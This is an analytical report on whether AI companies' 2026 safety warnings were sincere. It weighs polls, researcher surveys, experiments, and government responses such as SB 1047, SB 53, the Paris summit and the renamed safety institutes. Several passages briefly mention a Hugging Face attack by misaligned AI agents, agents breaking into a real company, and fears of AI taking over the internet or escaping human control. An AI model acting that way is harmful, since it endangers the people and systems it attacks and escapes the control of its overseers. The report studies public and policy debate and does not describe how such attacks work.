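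The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* reports that Anthropic's employees receive their shares after six months and that Coxon left after four, so he forfeited his shares and had nothing to gain from a higher Anthropic valuation. He still owned shares in OpenAI. Those would gain value if his posts made AI look powerful, but could lose much of it if governments adopted the temporary ban on improving models that he suggested might be necessary. On balance, his finances make a marketing motive unlikely, though they don't make his forecast more accurate. He also told Axios that he hadn't personally seen Anthropic compromise on safety to keep up with its rivals.

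Coxon's colleagues largely supported him. In a reply to his posts, Evan Hubinger admitted that Anthropic had no plan for aligning superintelligence. He added that the risk from present models was low and that he worried about future systems that improve themselves. That makes a poor advertisement, since customers can buy only the present models. Amodei said he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". O'Connell took this as agreement with a 10% chance of extinction, although Amodei's words don't commit him to any number.

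Journalists were divided. The New Republic gave Coxon the benefit of the doubt but called it a "curious time" to be resigning and talking up AI's destructive power, when Anthropic was about to sell shares. Ball, in Prospect, agreed with the linguist Emily Bender's objection that reporters defer to people inside the industry. That objection holds even if Coxon was sincere, because skill at training a model doesn't make someone an authority on human extinction.

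### The call to slow down

Four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei (2026) published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling on the industry to slow down. He says that a pause made little sense in 2023 because researchers could learn so little from the models of the time about the dangers of later ones. He says he changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up AI development and because the Hugging Face attack had shown what a group of misaligned agents could do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group might be able to take over the entire internet.

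Besides the embedded evaluators that Anthropic promised to admit, he proposed that AI companies in democracies agree on common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that their governments seek a wider agreement with authoritarian states. His essay links to an open letter from AI company employees who also call for pacing. Altman agreed, and Elon Musk replied, "Dario is right." Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk later said research was unlikely to slow and companies could instead hold back new capabilities from the public. A company that held back capabilities would lose some sales but still move closer to the systems Coxon feared.

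The capture charge is strongest against Amodei's call for a coordinated slowdown, which he writes would let developers do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that competition drives companies to take risks, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race Amodei wanted to slow. If everyone slows down together, the leader stays in front. Karpf proposes stronger public control over the companies, which doesn't require settling whether Amodei is sincere.

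The capture charge fits the details of Amodei's later proposal less well. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, sets out principles for a law under which governments could block a model's release or even its use inside the company. Developers might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build its successor, as Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports. That wait would hurt the leader most, because the company with the best model has the most to gain from using it to build the next one. Compulsory testing could instead favor the leader, since a bill of $20 million a year, for instance, would be trivial for Anthropic but might ruin a new competitor.

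Who does the testing would also matter a lot. Hot Air predicts that evaluators with ties to Anthropic would favour it. Such ties would be a good reason to make evaluators disclose their funding and to let a government agency choose them. But METR, the first evaluator Anthropic admitted, had already publicly contradicted the company about how fast its research was accelerating.

In September, Sacks answered Amodei more bluntly, saying that the leading companies could go ahead and slow down and should stop pretending they needed anyone's permission (Saunders 2026, *AIPolitics 29*). Anthropic had already argued that a lone pause achieves little, but it could still act alone, and in November Amodei announced that it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He also says that Anthropic has given up revenue or much of its commercial lead at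 many points. A six-week delay in the middle of a race is stronger evidence that Anthropic's warnings are sincere than another essay would be, though outsiders can't tell how much of the delay it would have needed anyway.

If the warnings were a plan to win favourable laws, they had not worked by early December. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a "chilly reception" for Amodei's proposals outside Anthropic. Some of the politicians who took the danger most seriously wanted much harsher laws. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, responded to the second essay by promoting a bill he had written with Senator Bernie Sanders to permanently outlaw superintelligent AI.

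## What surveys and experiments show about public and researcher opinion

In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September 2026, 69% of Americans said they had followed the news that big AI companies were calling for a slowdown. Critics who call the September warnings marketing, and defenders who call them a marketing disaster, both assume they know how the public reacted. Polls and experiments can test some of those assumptions.

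### Support for slowing down

In an online Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 American adults, 73% worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm to society, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. Asked about slowing AI development, 55% called it a good thing, 13% called it a bad thing, and the rest weren't sure or didn't answer.

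The same poll found that 39% thought AI was having a negative effect on society, up from 36% in August. That was the highest figure since Reuters/Ipsos began asking in March, but the rise may be due to chance. If the August sample was about as large, the two results could differ by nearly four points without any change in public opinion.

Other pollsters worded their questions about the speed of AI development differently. Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026) reports a survey that the research firm Public First ran for Politico a few days earlier. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) covers a survey by AP-NORC, a polling centre that the Associated Press helps to run. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* describes the network's own poll from December 2025.

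| Poll | Sample | Choice offered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters/Ipsos, September 2026 | 1,277 adults | Slowing AI development would be good or bad | 55% good, 13% bad |
| Politico/Public First, September 2026 | 2,064 adults | Pause AI development to reduce risks, or carry on | 48% pause, 31% carry on |
| AP-NORC, published October 2026 | US adults | AI is developing too fast, too slowly or about right | 64% too fast, 8% too slowly |
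| Fox News, December 2025 | 1,001 registered voters | Develop AI carefully, or rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% carefully, 20% rapidly |

Support for caution ranges from 48% to about 80%, and wording probably explains most of the difference. Fox News asked voters to choose between care and haste, and few people oppose care. Politico asked respondents to choose between a pause and carrying on, and 22% said they didn't know. Someone who wants AI to advance a little more slowly would give the cautious answer in the other three polls but might well reject a pause.

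CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports on a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults, conducted from 16 to 18 September, in which very few Americans wanted to stop AI altogether. Most respondents worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and a larger share worried that people would use the models to harm others. But most also thought the country had to develop AI faster than China. When a Reuters/Ipsos poll made people choose, 73% put safe and responsible development before staying ahead of the rest of the world. Many of them presumably want both, and would be unhappy with a government that gave up either.

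### How many people believe the danger

Pollsters have been asking Americans about extinction from AI since at least 2023. Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) reported early poll results for the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, a think tank that favours caution. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), a blog post, cites a survey for Yahoo News, and The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports the magazine's own poll.

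| Poll | Sample | What people judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute/YouGov, July 2023 | 1,001 voters | Whether AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race | About 75% said it could |
| Yahoo News/YouGov, October 2025 | 1,770 adults | How likely AI was to destroy humanity | 53% said somewhat or very likely |
| The Argument, May to June 2026 | 3,008 registered voters | Whether humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% said likely |
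| Politico/Public First, September 2026 | 2,064 adults | How great a risk AI posed of destroying humanity | 17% said it almost certainly would, 20% saw a significant risk, 26% a moderate one |

Belief in the danger probably did not halve between October 2025 and June 2026. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% could agree that AI "could" threaten humanity and call that a moderate risk, yet deny that extinction was likely. Depending on the cutoff, the Politico poll's results would support a headline that 17% of Americans expect AI to destroy humanity or that 63% see at least a moderate risk of it.

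Even so, only a minority of Americans seem to think extinction by AI is pure science fiction. At most 37% of Politico's respondents could have held that view, and that figure includes anyone who didn't know.

Polls have found concern about AI on both the left and the right. Fortune (2023) reported a poll in which 61% of Americans thought AI could threaten humanity, including 70% of Trump voters and 60% of Biden voters. In the Politico poll three years later, 72% of people on the left and 61% on the right saw at least a moderate risk. The questions differed, so the apparent reversal may not be real. But Republicans are now also less likely than Democrats to say that AI is developing too fast (about half versus three-quarters in the AP-NORC poll), which would make sense if some voters have been influenced by a president who calls the danger a hoax.

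Familiarity with AI doesn't seem to calm people either. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 1,397 adults in live telephone interviews in March. Among those who said they knew a great deal about AI, 50% were very concerned about it, compared with 31% of those who said they knew hardly anything. Respondents rated their own knowledge, and some may have learned about AI because it worried them. Still, the result suggests that concern about AI isn't limited to people who know little about it.

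### Whether people trust the companies

People can believe a warning while distrusting the company that issues it. This is probably common, since 73% of Americans think AI companies do too little about serious harm.

Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 27% of Americans trust businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025. Among adults under 30, that share fell from 30% to 20%, and the share with no trust at all rose from 29% to 41%. Quinnipiac found that 76% of adults thought businesses weren't open enough about their use of AI. Both questions cover any business that uses AI, such as a bank that screens loan applications with it, so they are only indirect evidence of opinion about the companies that build AI models.

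Respondents are no more favorable when surveys name the developers. Veleonis' *America's AI Leaders Built the Case for Scale Before Earning Public Trust* (2026), a press release from a consultancy that advises companies on public opinion, describes a May poll of 1,566 registered voters. The pollsters asked which of eight technology companies voters trusted most to develop AI responsibly. Google came first with 10%, while 59% chose none of them or were unsure.

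Dario Amodei has worked harder than most of his rivals to be known for caution, but it's unclear whether the public gives him credit for it. In the Veleonis poll, people with a bad opinion of him outnumbered those with a good one by 33 percentage points. The gap for Altman was 51 points, but Amodei may have done better only because fewer voters had heard of him. TechRadar's *Young people increasingly don't trust AI* reports a CNBC and Generation Lab survey of 1,088 Americans aged 18 to 34, in which 75% did not trust Amodei to act responsibly on AI and about 70% did not trust Altman to. Neither poll is evidence that warning about danger reliably wins trust.

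None of these pollsters reported asking whether the warnings were sincere. The question about trust in company leaders comes closest, but a leader can be honest about extinction and still be irresponsible in other ways. On 13 November YouGov asked an even broader question about the leaders of major AI companies, *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders* (2026). Respondents who believed Amodei about rogue agents but not about jobs could not have expressed that in their answers.

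Polls give some idea of how many Americans find the danger far-fetched or the companies' efforts inadequate, but not of how many share the complaints that safety is marketing or nannying. The 73% in the Reuters/Ipsos poll would include both people who think the warnings are a sales pitch and people who think the companies are sincere but failing, and the pollsters didn't report asking about refusals.

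Many American voters distrust AI companies but also doubt that the government would regulate AI well. In 2023 the AI Policy Institute found that 82% of voters didn't trust technology executives to regulate AI. Yet when Fox News asked who should oversee AI, the most popular choice was the industry, with 28%. State governments got 26%, Congress 24% and the president 11%, so most voters preferred some part of government but disagreed on which. In the Veleonis poll, 58% wanted more federal regulation, but 83% didn't trust Congress to do it responsibly. AP-NORC found that about four in ten Americans trusted neither party on AI.

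Nearly all these figures are American. In Britain, TechRadar's *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* reports that 59% of people had an unfavourable opinion of AI companies, a worse result than for arms manufacturers. Daily users of AI were the only group with more favourable opinions (41%) than unfavourable ones (34%), while 76% of non-users were unfavourable. YouGov concludes that people who use AI more are more likely to view AI companies favourably. This doesn't show that using a chatbot builds trust, because people who dislike AI companies may avoid their products.

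### How little the issue counts

In The Argument's poll, 27% of voters thought extinction from AI was likely, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction was likely but didn't put AI in their top two.

If 27% of voters thought extinction likely, and 25% thought so but left AI out of their top two priorities, then only about 2% both thought extinction likely and prioritised AI. The other 4% who prioritised AI didn't think extinction likely.

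| | AI in top two issues | AI not in top two | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think extinction likely | 2% | 25% | 27% |
| Don't think so | 4% | 69% | 73% |
| All voters | 6% | 94% | 100% |

About 7% of those who thought extinction likely made AI a priority, compared with 5% to 6% of everyone else. Rounding could account for the difference. Voters who care most about AI may mostly have other reasons, such as jobs or data centres. Persuading more people that AI could kill everyone might do little to change how they vote.

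The magazine's headline claim that these voters "don't care" goes too far, because a voter with two choices might pick the cost of living and health care and still care about AI. SmarterArticles makes a similar contrast between fear and behaviour. In the Yahoo News survey, most people thought AI would probably destroy humanity, yet 85% of those who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. But using chatbots doesn't prove that the fear is shallow, because one person giving them up wouldn't make extinction any less likely.

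The poll also took place before the attack on Hugging Face and the resignations that followed. Lakshya Jain, who runs The Argument's polling, thinks opinion can change quickly once a danger stops being theoretical. He compares AI with abortion, on which polls did little to predict how badly Republicans would do in 2022 after the Supreme Court overturned Roe v. Wade. AP-NORC found in October that about eight in ten Americans thought it "extremely" or "very" important for the government to keep AI under human control. That doesn't show that Jain was right, because people could rate as many goals important as they liked, and about as many gave protecting workers the same rating.

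Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver who spoke to the Associated Press about that poll, mentioned the film *Terminator* and said that people relate to it. But his main concern was that self-driving trucks would take his job.

### What AI researchers think

Technologists are a harder audience for safety researchers than the public, because they can judge some of the technical claims for themselves. Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research project that studies the future of AI, has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI venues. It ran its latest survey, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in late 2024 and published the results in September 2026.

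According to Alexander, 72% of these researchers wanted the field to prioritize safety research more. More than half thought there was at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech news report, gives a median of 10% and an average of 18% for the 1,489 answers to that question. The average is higher because some researchers gave very high estimates.

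Support for safety research has grown over the past decade. In a 2016 survey, 47% of researchers wanted it to have more priority. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) put the figure at 68% in a similar survey, but warned that different definitions might explain part of the increase. It described AI safety as making systems "more robust, more trustworthy, and better at behaving in accordance with the operator's intentions". Hardly any engineer would oppose that, so researchers can support more safety research without fearing extinction.

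AI Impacts' results were nearly two years old when it published them, and Alexander expects a new survey would find more concern. A small one from October 2026 suggests he may be partly right. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), a Romanian news report, describes a survey of 103 AI researchers by the technology site Cybernews. About 30% found it very plausible that an AI able to improve itself would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33% found it somewhat plausible. Almost 40% wanted to slow development of the most advanced systems. Yet 48.5% expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run, and most thought the greatest risks came from how people would use the technology.

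As far as the surveys can show, Alexander's claim that outside experts are as worried as insiders holds for extinction in general, but not for every scenario. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) draws on interviews with 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, but the academics were more sceptical than laboratory staff that this automation would lead to explosive growth. The staff may have seen evidence that the academics hadn't, or people who expect explosive growth may be keener to work where it might happen. Interviews alone can't show which explanation is right.

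### Who answers the surveys

Only about a tenth of the researchers whom AI Impacts contacted for its 2024 survey replied. If people who worry about AI were keener to reply, the survey would exaggerate the field's concern. Let s be the share of replies that favour more safety research, and r how many times likelier supporters are than everyone else to reply. Then

true share = s / (s + r(1 − s)).

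Among respondents, 72% were supporters. The true share would be 63% if supporters were one and a half times as likely to reply as others, and 56% if they were twice as likely. It would fall to half only if they were about 2.6 times as likely. A moderate response bias would therefore shrink the majority without reversing it, but nobody has measured the difference in response rates.

The survey's lead author defends its methods in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, using the 2023 survey as the example. Of those contacted for that survey, 15% replied. The invitation mentioned "the future of AI progress" and said nothing about risk. AI Impacts offered to pay respondents and sent many reminders, which should bring in people with no strong interest in the topic. About 95% of those who answered one question reached the end, so hardly anyone quit when they reached the questions about extinction.

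Only 10.3% of respondents said they had been particularly interested in the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. If the same was true in 2024, and all of those people wanted more safety research, excluding them would lower support for it only from 72% to 69%. In 2023, the median estimate of the risk was 5% both for researchers who had given the subject little or no thought and for the whole group.

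This is good evidence that safety campaigners didn't produce the headline figure, but weaker evidence that 5% is a considered estimate. A researcher who has barely thought about extinction may answer "5%" to mean "unlikely, but I can't rule it out". AI Impacts itself advises readers to treat the answers as rough, and the survey's lead author has a stake in defending them.

Some biases could instead have lowered the figure. In 2023, people with a first degree from Asia were less likely than average to reply, and those who did tended to see more risk, so more replies from them might have raised it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that such surveys may also attract researchers who are unusually optimistic about the field's potential.

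*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, describes AI Impacts' 2023 survey, for which the project widened its search and got 2,778 replies. Margaret Mitchell, the chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, objected that the survey still left out the main conferences on AI and ethics. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes her as calling these the "top AI venues" for that subject. Her objection is fair, because people who study discrimination by today's systems are AI researchers too, and they might rank the dangers differently.

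### Why some researchers remain unconvinced

Unfamiliarity with the arguments may keep many technologists from taking AI safety seriously. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with graduate training, published research or professional experience in machine learning, and asked how well they knew four ideas from AI safety. One was instrumental convergence, the theory that an AI with almost any goal will also pursue certain sub-goals, such as staying switched on. 21% said they knew it well or fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or had heard only the name.

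People who knew the safety concepts worried more. Of those familiar with scalable oversight (ways of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that some scepticism may come from not knowing the research rather than from rejecting it.

His data allow other explanations. Someone who already fears AI has more reason to read about it, so worry may lead to familiarity instead of the reverse. About 9% of the sample worked on AI safety, and their answers alone would strengthen the correlation. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was also small, at −0.23, so each accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the other. The 15% figure comes from about four people.

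Knowing the jargon is also a doubtful test of understanding. Most respondents didn't know the term "instrumental convergence", but 51% agreed that advanced AI would develop drives for self-preservation and control, which is much the same idea. When safety researchers complain that critics don't know the literature, they may sometimes mean only that the critics don't know its vocabulary.

Field also asked respondents how far they agreed with common objections.

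| Statement | Agreed |
|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% |
| Human-level AI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives | 37% |
| We can always just turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% |
| Safety work often slows important progress and wastes time | 17% |

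The first two answers, 77% and 43%, add up to 120%, so at least a fifth of the sample must think both that researchers should worry about catastrophe and that people exaggerate it. Those views are compatible, which makes "sceptic" a misleading label for anyone who thinks the risks are overstated. The last answer suggests that these technologists think better of safety work than of predictions of doom.

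In their written comments, some respondents objected to the arguments' style as much as to their conclusions. One complained that a passage had "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events", and another said its author had extrapolated from a graph in a way no scientist should. A third thought the pressing danger was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways". These respondents had read a sample of the safety literature and disliked it, so reading more wouldn't necessarily win them over.

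Some of the objections have also become outdated. In Field's survey, only 27% of respondents thought that existing methods could produce AI better than the best human scientists at scientific research. In the Cybernews survey of October 2026, more than a fifth of researchers thought that general AI already existed, though that survey defined it less strictly, as a system that matches a well-trained person across many intellectual tasks.

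### Whether extinction stories distract people

Surveys show what people believe but are bad at showing why. Experimenters can do better by randomly assigning people different messages to read and comparing the groups afterwards. If the groups are large enough, any difference between them should come from the message.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025, PNAS) ran three online experiments, with 10,800 participants in total, to test the charge that warnings about extinction distract people from present harms. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described the harm it was already doing to society, or emphasised its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe, but no less concerned about immediate harms. Participants worried much more about the immediate harms to begin with.

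This is the best evidence against the charge that warnings about future AI distract readers from the harms of existing technology. Lawmakers could still neglect those harms even if every voter kept both dangers in mind.

Polls are consistent with the experiments. The share of Americans who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026 in Quinnipiac's polls. In Gallup's surveys, it rose from 73% in 2025 to 79% in 2026. The public heard a lot about extinction in that period and still became more worried about jobs. Polls can't rule out that this worry would have risen even faster if nobody had mentioned extinction.

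### Messages, messengers and outside checks

Field's survey included a smaller experiment in which respondents rated their agreement with nine statements, read one of four short passages chosen at random, and then rated the statements again. One passage was a summary of the alignment problem by the Berkeley professor Stuart Russell. Another was an old warning about technology by Bill Joy, and a third was a vivid scenario of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth, used as the comparison, was a WIRED news article about preventing misuse that mentioned neither human-level AI nor extinction.

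Respondents became slightly more worried about AI on average, but not by enough to rule out chance. They found Russell's passage the most convincing, though the differences between passages weren't statistically significant. Field takes their reluctance to change their minds as a sign that experts hold robust and distinct worldviews.

His experiment was too small to show that. Only 87 people finished the reading and reached the final part of the survey, about 22 for each passage. With groups that small, comparing answers after reading would usually miss a difference between two passages of less than about one point on the five-point scale. Comparing each person's answers before and after reading would detect somewhat smaller effects, but it would almost certainly miss a shift of a fifth of a point, which would matter if millions of people read the passage.

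The design also can't separate the effect of an argument from the effect of who makes it. Russell's passage differs from Aschenbrenner's in author, argument and tone, so even if Russell's were clearly more persuasive, the result wouldn't show which difference was responsible. To isolate the author's effect, experimenters would need to give everyone the same text and change only the name at the top, for instance to an Anthropic executive, a professor with no company ties or a government official.

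AI Impacts avoids the problem of size by varying the questions it asks instead of what respondents read. In 2023 it randomly assigned researchers to one of three versions of a question about extinction. The median answer to each version was 5% or 10%, so one badly worded question is unlikely to have produced the result. Other answers are less stable. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that asking researchers about the future of AI in different ways produced substantially different answers.

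Neither Field nor Hoes and Gilardi tested whether an independent audit or a safety label makes people trust a company more. Costly signaling theory suggests that an audit should, because a company that cuts corners has more to fear from an inspector. But the public may not reason that way. If wording sways people as much as it did in Quek's experiment, a reassuring label might work as well as a real inspection, which would be a problem because labels cost less.

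A fair test would give everyone the same warning about a dangerous model. One group would see only the warning, a second would also see the company's own test results, and a third would instead see the warning with results from a government laboratory. The experimenters would then ask separately whether the danger was real, whether the company was sincere and whether people trusted it to handle the danger. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in trust from 27% to 32%, they would need about 1,300 people in each group, or 3,900 in all. A national pollster could run a survey that large, but it would be 35 times the size of Field's sample.

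### One headline and months of news

An online experiment usually measures opinion minutes after people read something, and they may have forgotten it by the following week. But people who read the warnings in the news in September 2026 saw them repeatedly, alongside replies from people who called them nonsense or advertising. They could also stop reading when they got bored, whereas participants in an experiment read whatever the researcher gives them.

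Repetition could strengthen or weaken a headline's effect. A first headline about extinction might frighten people without changing their concern about jobs, but a year of such headlines might make them tired of the whole subject and, as Jones fears, less willing to believe the next warning. An experiment with a single headline cannot detect that kind of fatigue.

An experiment like that also can't include the events behind the news. Most participants who read an invented story about rogue agents know that nothing depends on it. The Americans who answered pollsters in September had just learned that real agents had broken into a real company, and that some of the people who build such systems were frightened. Polls from that month measure the combined effect of the attack, the warnings and the arguments about them, so they can't show how much each contributed.

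Researchers could learn more by following the same few thousand people for a year and sending a random half of them a regular digest of AI safety news. Some people would drop out, which would be a problem, and those who didn't get the digest would still see some of the same news. But researchers could find out whether people who hear a warning for the twentieth time still believe it, and whether they think better of the company that issued it.

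## How governments have received arguments for AI safety

Pollsters have often asked voters about AI safety but seldom asked the officials who would have to act on it. The best available evidence of how those officials received the arguments is what they have signed, vetoed and funded. Officials may change position because of new evidence of danger, a new way of describing it, or ordinary politics such as elections and trade. Dates and documents sometimes help identify the reason.

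### Bletchley and the first institutes

In November 2023 the British government held the first international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, joined the European Union in signing a declaration that the most advanced models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Signing required little of them, but Britain and the United States also each set up an AI Safety Institute to test advanced models, which took money and scarce technical staff.

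Framing and politics explain why governments welcomed arguments for AI safety in 2023 at least as well as evidence does. Little new evidence of catastrophic danger appeared that year, but ChatGPT had made AI a subject every minister had to have a view on, and hundreds of researchers and executives had signed a one-sentence warning about the risk of extinction from AI. Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, was also looking for a field in which the country could lead the world.

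Governments that accepted the case for safety still disagreed about which harms it covered. In a London speech during the week of the UK's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, Kamala Harris, then US vice president, asked whether it was not "existential" for an old man to lose his health cover because of a faulty algorithm.

### Why California's governor vetoed SB 1047

SB 1047 was a California bill about catastrophic harm from very large AI models. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reports that the bill would have required developers to submit safety plans to the state attorney general and to be able to turn off models they directly controlled. The attorney general could have held developers liable if those models caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety.

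Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) argued that the bill could give the public "a false sense of security" because it covered only the largest and most expensive models, while smaller, specialised ones might prove as dangerous. He also said that it ignored whether a system was used for risky purposes, and that it wasn't based on enough evidence about where the technology was heading.

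In his message vetoing SB 1047, Governor Gavin Newsom wrote that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he disagreed with anyone who said there was no problem to solve. The bill's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, was still answering the complaint that the dangers were science fiction. He told KQED that people were already trying to cause such harms, for example by shutting down the electric grid, and that the issue was whether AI would make this easier.

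Newsom's objection that SB 1047 covered only the largest models probably wasn't decisive, because exactly a year after vetoing it he signed SB 53, which also applies only to models trained with enormous computing power. Its strictest duties fall only on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. By then, a panel of experts Newsom had appointed had published a report on how to regulate AI, which met his demand for evidence. SB 53 also required much less than SB 1047. It left out the shutdown switch and focused on publishing safety plans and reporting incidents.

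Helen Toner, the former OpenAI board member, emphasises the panel's role. In her 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, she called SB 53 an "astonishing triumph of sensible policymaking over distorted rhetoric". She also conceded that it was a smaller step than SB 1047, with less potential for both good and harm. Technology investors and several Californian members of Congress had opposed SB 1047 in a bitter fight, so a weaker bill would have faced less opposition even without the panel's report. The two explanations for SB 53's success are hard to separate because the panel's advice shaped the bill.

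### Vance in Paris

The organisers of the February 2025 intergovernmental summit in Paris replaced "Safety" in the summit's title with "Action". Vice President JD Vance said there that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety (transcript in Roll Call, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*, 2025). He added that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future, according to The Washington Times (2025).

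Vance made a serious argument that restricting AI now would unfairly benefit established companies. He cited Europe's privacy law, which he said burdens small firms with legal costs they can hardly afford. Such fixed costs do hurt small companies most, but his argument is weaker against laws that exempt them, as SB 53 later did.

He also distinguished between protecting a child from a predator online and stopping an adult from reading an opinion that a government considers misinformation. Many people who worry about dangerous AI would agree with him, but the word "safety" had come to cover both.

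Some people in the United States had been waiting for a speech like Vance's. In *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, praised the speech for rejecting European caution. Richards (2025), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, called it a "much-needed paradigm shift" away from treating AI as inherently a safety issue.

Donald Trump's election explains the change in the American position better than evidence does. He revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI on his first day in office, three weeks before the speech. No discovery that January had made AI look safer, and the summit's scientific report, led by Yoshua Bengio, warned that models might themselves become dangerous.

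### New names for the institutes

Three days after Vance's speech, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In the press release *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the government said the institute would focus on the most serious risks, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and not on "bias or freedom of speech". Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said in the same release that the institute's work "won't change". The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start.

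If Hogarth was right, the institute was already studying the risks its new name describes, so new evidence can't explain the change. *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* reports that the change followed controversy over signs that the government was losing interest in safety, and came after Britain had joined the United States in refusing to sign the Paris summit's declaration. The British government had complained that the declaration didn't address national security well enough. Politics most likely explains the timing, but Vance's speech came only three days before the change, too late to have prompted the whole plan.

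Ten days later, Kyle (2025) defended the change in a letter to the chair of Parliament's science and technology committee. He cited a "clear upward trend" over 18 months in the AI capabilities most relevant to national security, and said the new name matched what the public expected of such a body. Other parts of his department would deal with bias. He also told this specialist audience that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them, and that he was still concerned about AI escaping human control. His press release for the general public had led with criminals and left out the danger from the models themselves.

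The US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, complained that officials had used national security as an excuse for censorship and regulation. WIRED had already reported in March that new instructions to the institute's research partners no longer mentioned AI safety, responsible AI or fairness, and included a request to reduce "ideological bias".

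If the new names brought new priorities, the institutes' work should look different afterwards.

| | UK institute | US institute |
|---|---|---|
| New name | AI Security Institute, February 2025 | Center for AI Standards and Innovation, June 2025 |
| Work that continued | Testing models for cyber, chemical and biological risks, and research on keeping models under control | Voluntary agreements to test developers' models, and tests for cyber and biological risks |
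| Work that it dropped or reduced | Bias, which its founding plan had included | Fairness and responsible AI |
| Work that it added | A team on criminal misuse, and closer ties with defence and security agencies | Assessing foreign models, and resisting foreign rules that burden American companies |

Of the two institutes, the British one changed less. In July 2025 it launched a £15 million international fund for alignment research, which goes beyond ordinary crime-fighting. In 2026 it tested how well Claude Mythos Preview could carry out a cyberattack, the same kind of work it had done under its old name. The AI Security Institute now describes its mission as giving governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI, and it has moved to the Cabinet Office, which is closer to the prime minister. Kyle had said the work wouldn't change, which was roughly true of catastrophic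 risks but not of bias.

CAISI changed more. It kept testing American models with their developers' consent, but its best-known report of 2025 compared models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with American ones. CAISI found DeepSeek's models less secure and also measured how often they repeated the Chinese Communist Party's claims. The US government was therefore still studying political slant, at least in Chinese models, after telling its researchers to stop studying fairness.

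The AI Now Institute, a research group that studies AI's effects on society, was critical of the British institute's change from "safety" to "security". Its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* described the British institute's partnership with military scientists as a turn towards using advanced AI in defence, and warned that such systems have security weaknesses that could endanger the country. The warning is fair, because a security institute may find it easier to ask how an enemy could use AI than to ask whether its own side should use it.

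### Accusations of censorship and capture

In July 2025 Trump signed an order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It required agencies to buy only language models that were truthful and ideologically neutral. One of its examples was a model that had changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and other historical figures when asked for pictures of them. Google had apologised for similar errors in 2024, so the complaint had some basis. But the errors came from clumsy attempts to make pictures more diverse, and had nothing to do with efforts to stop models from helping to build weapons.

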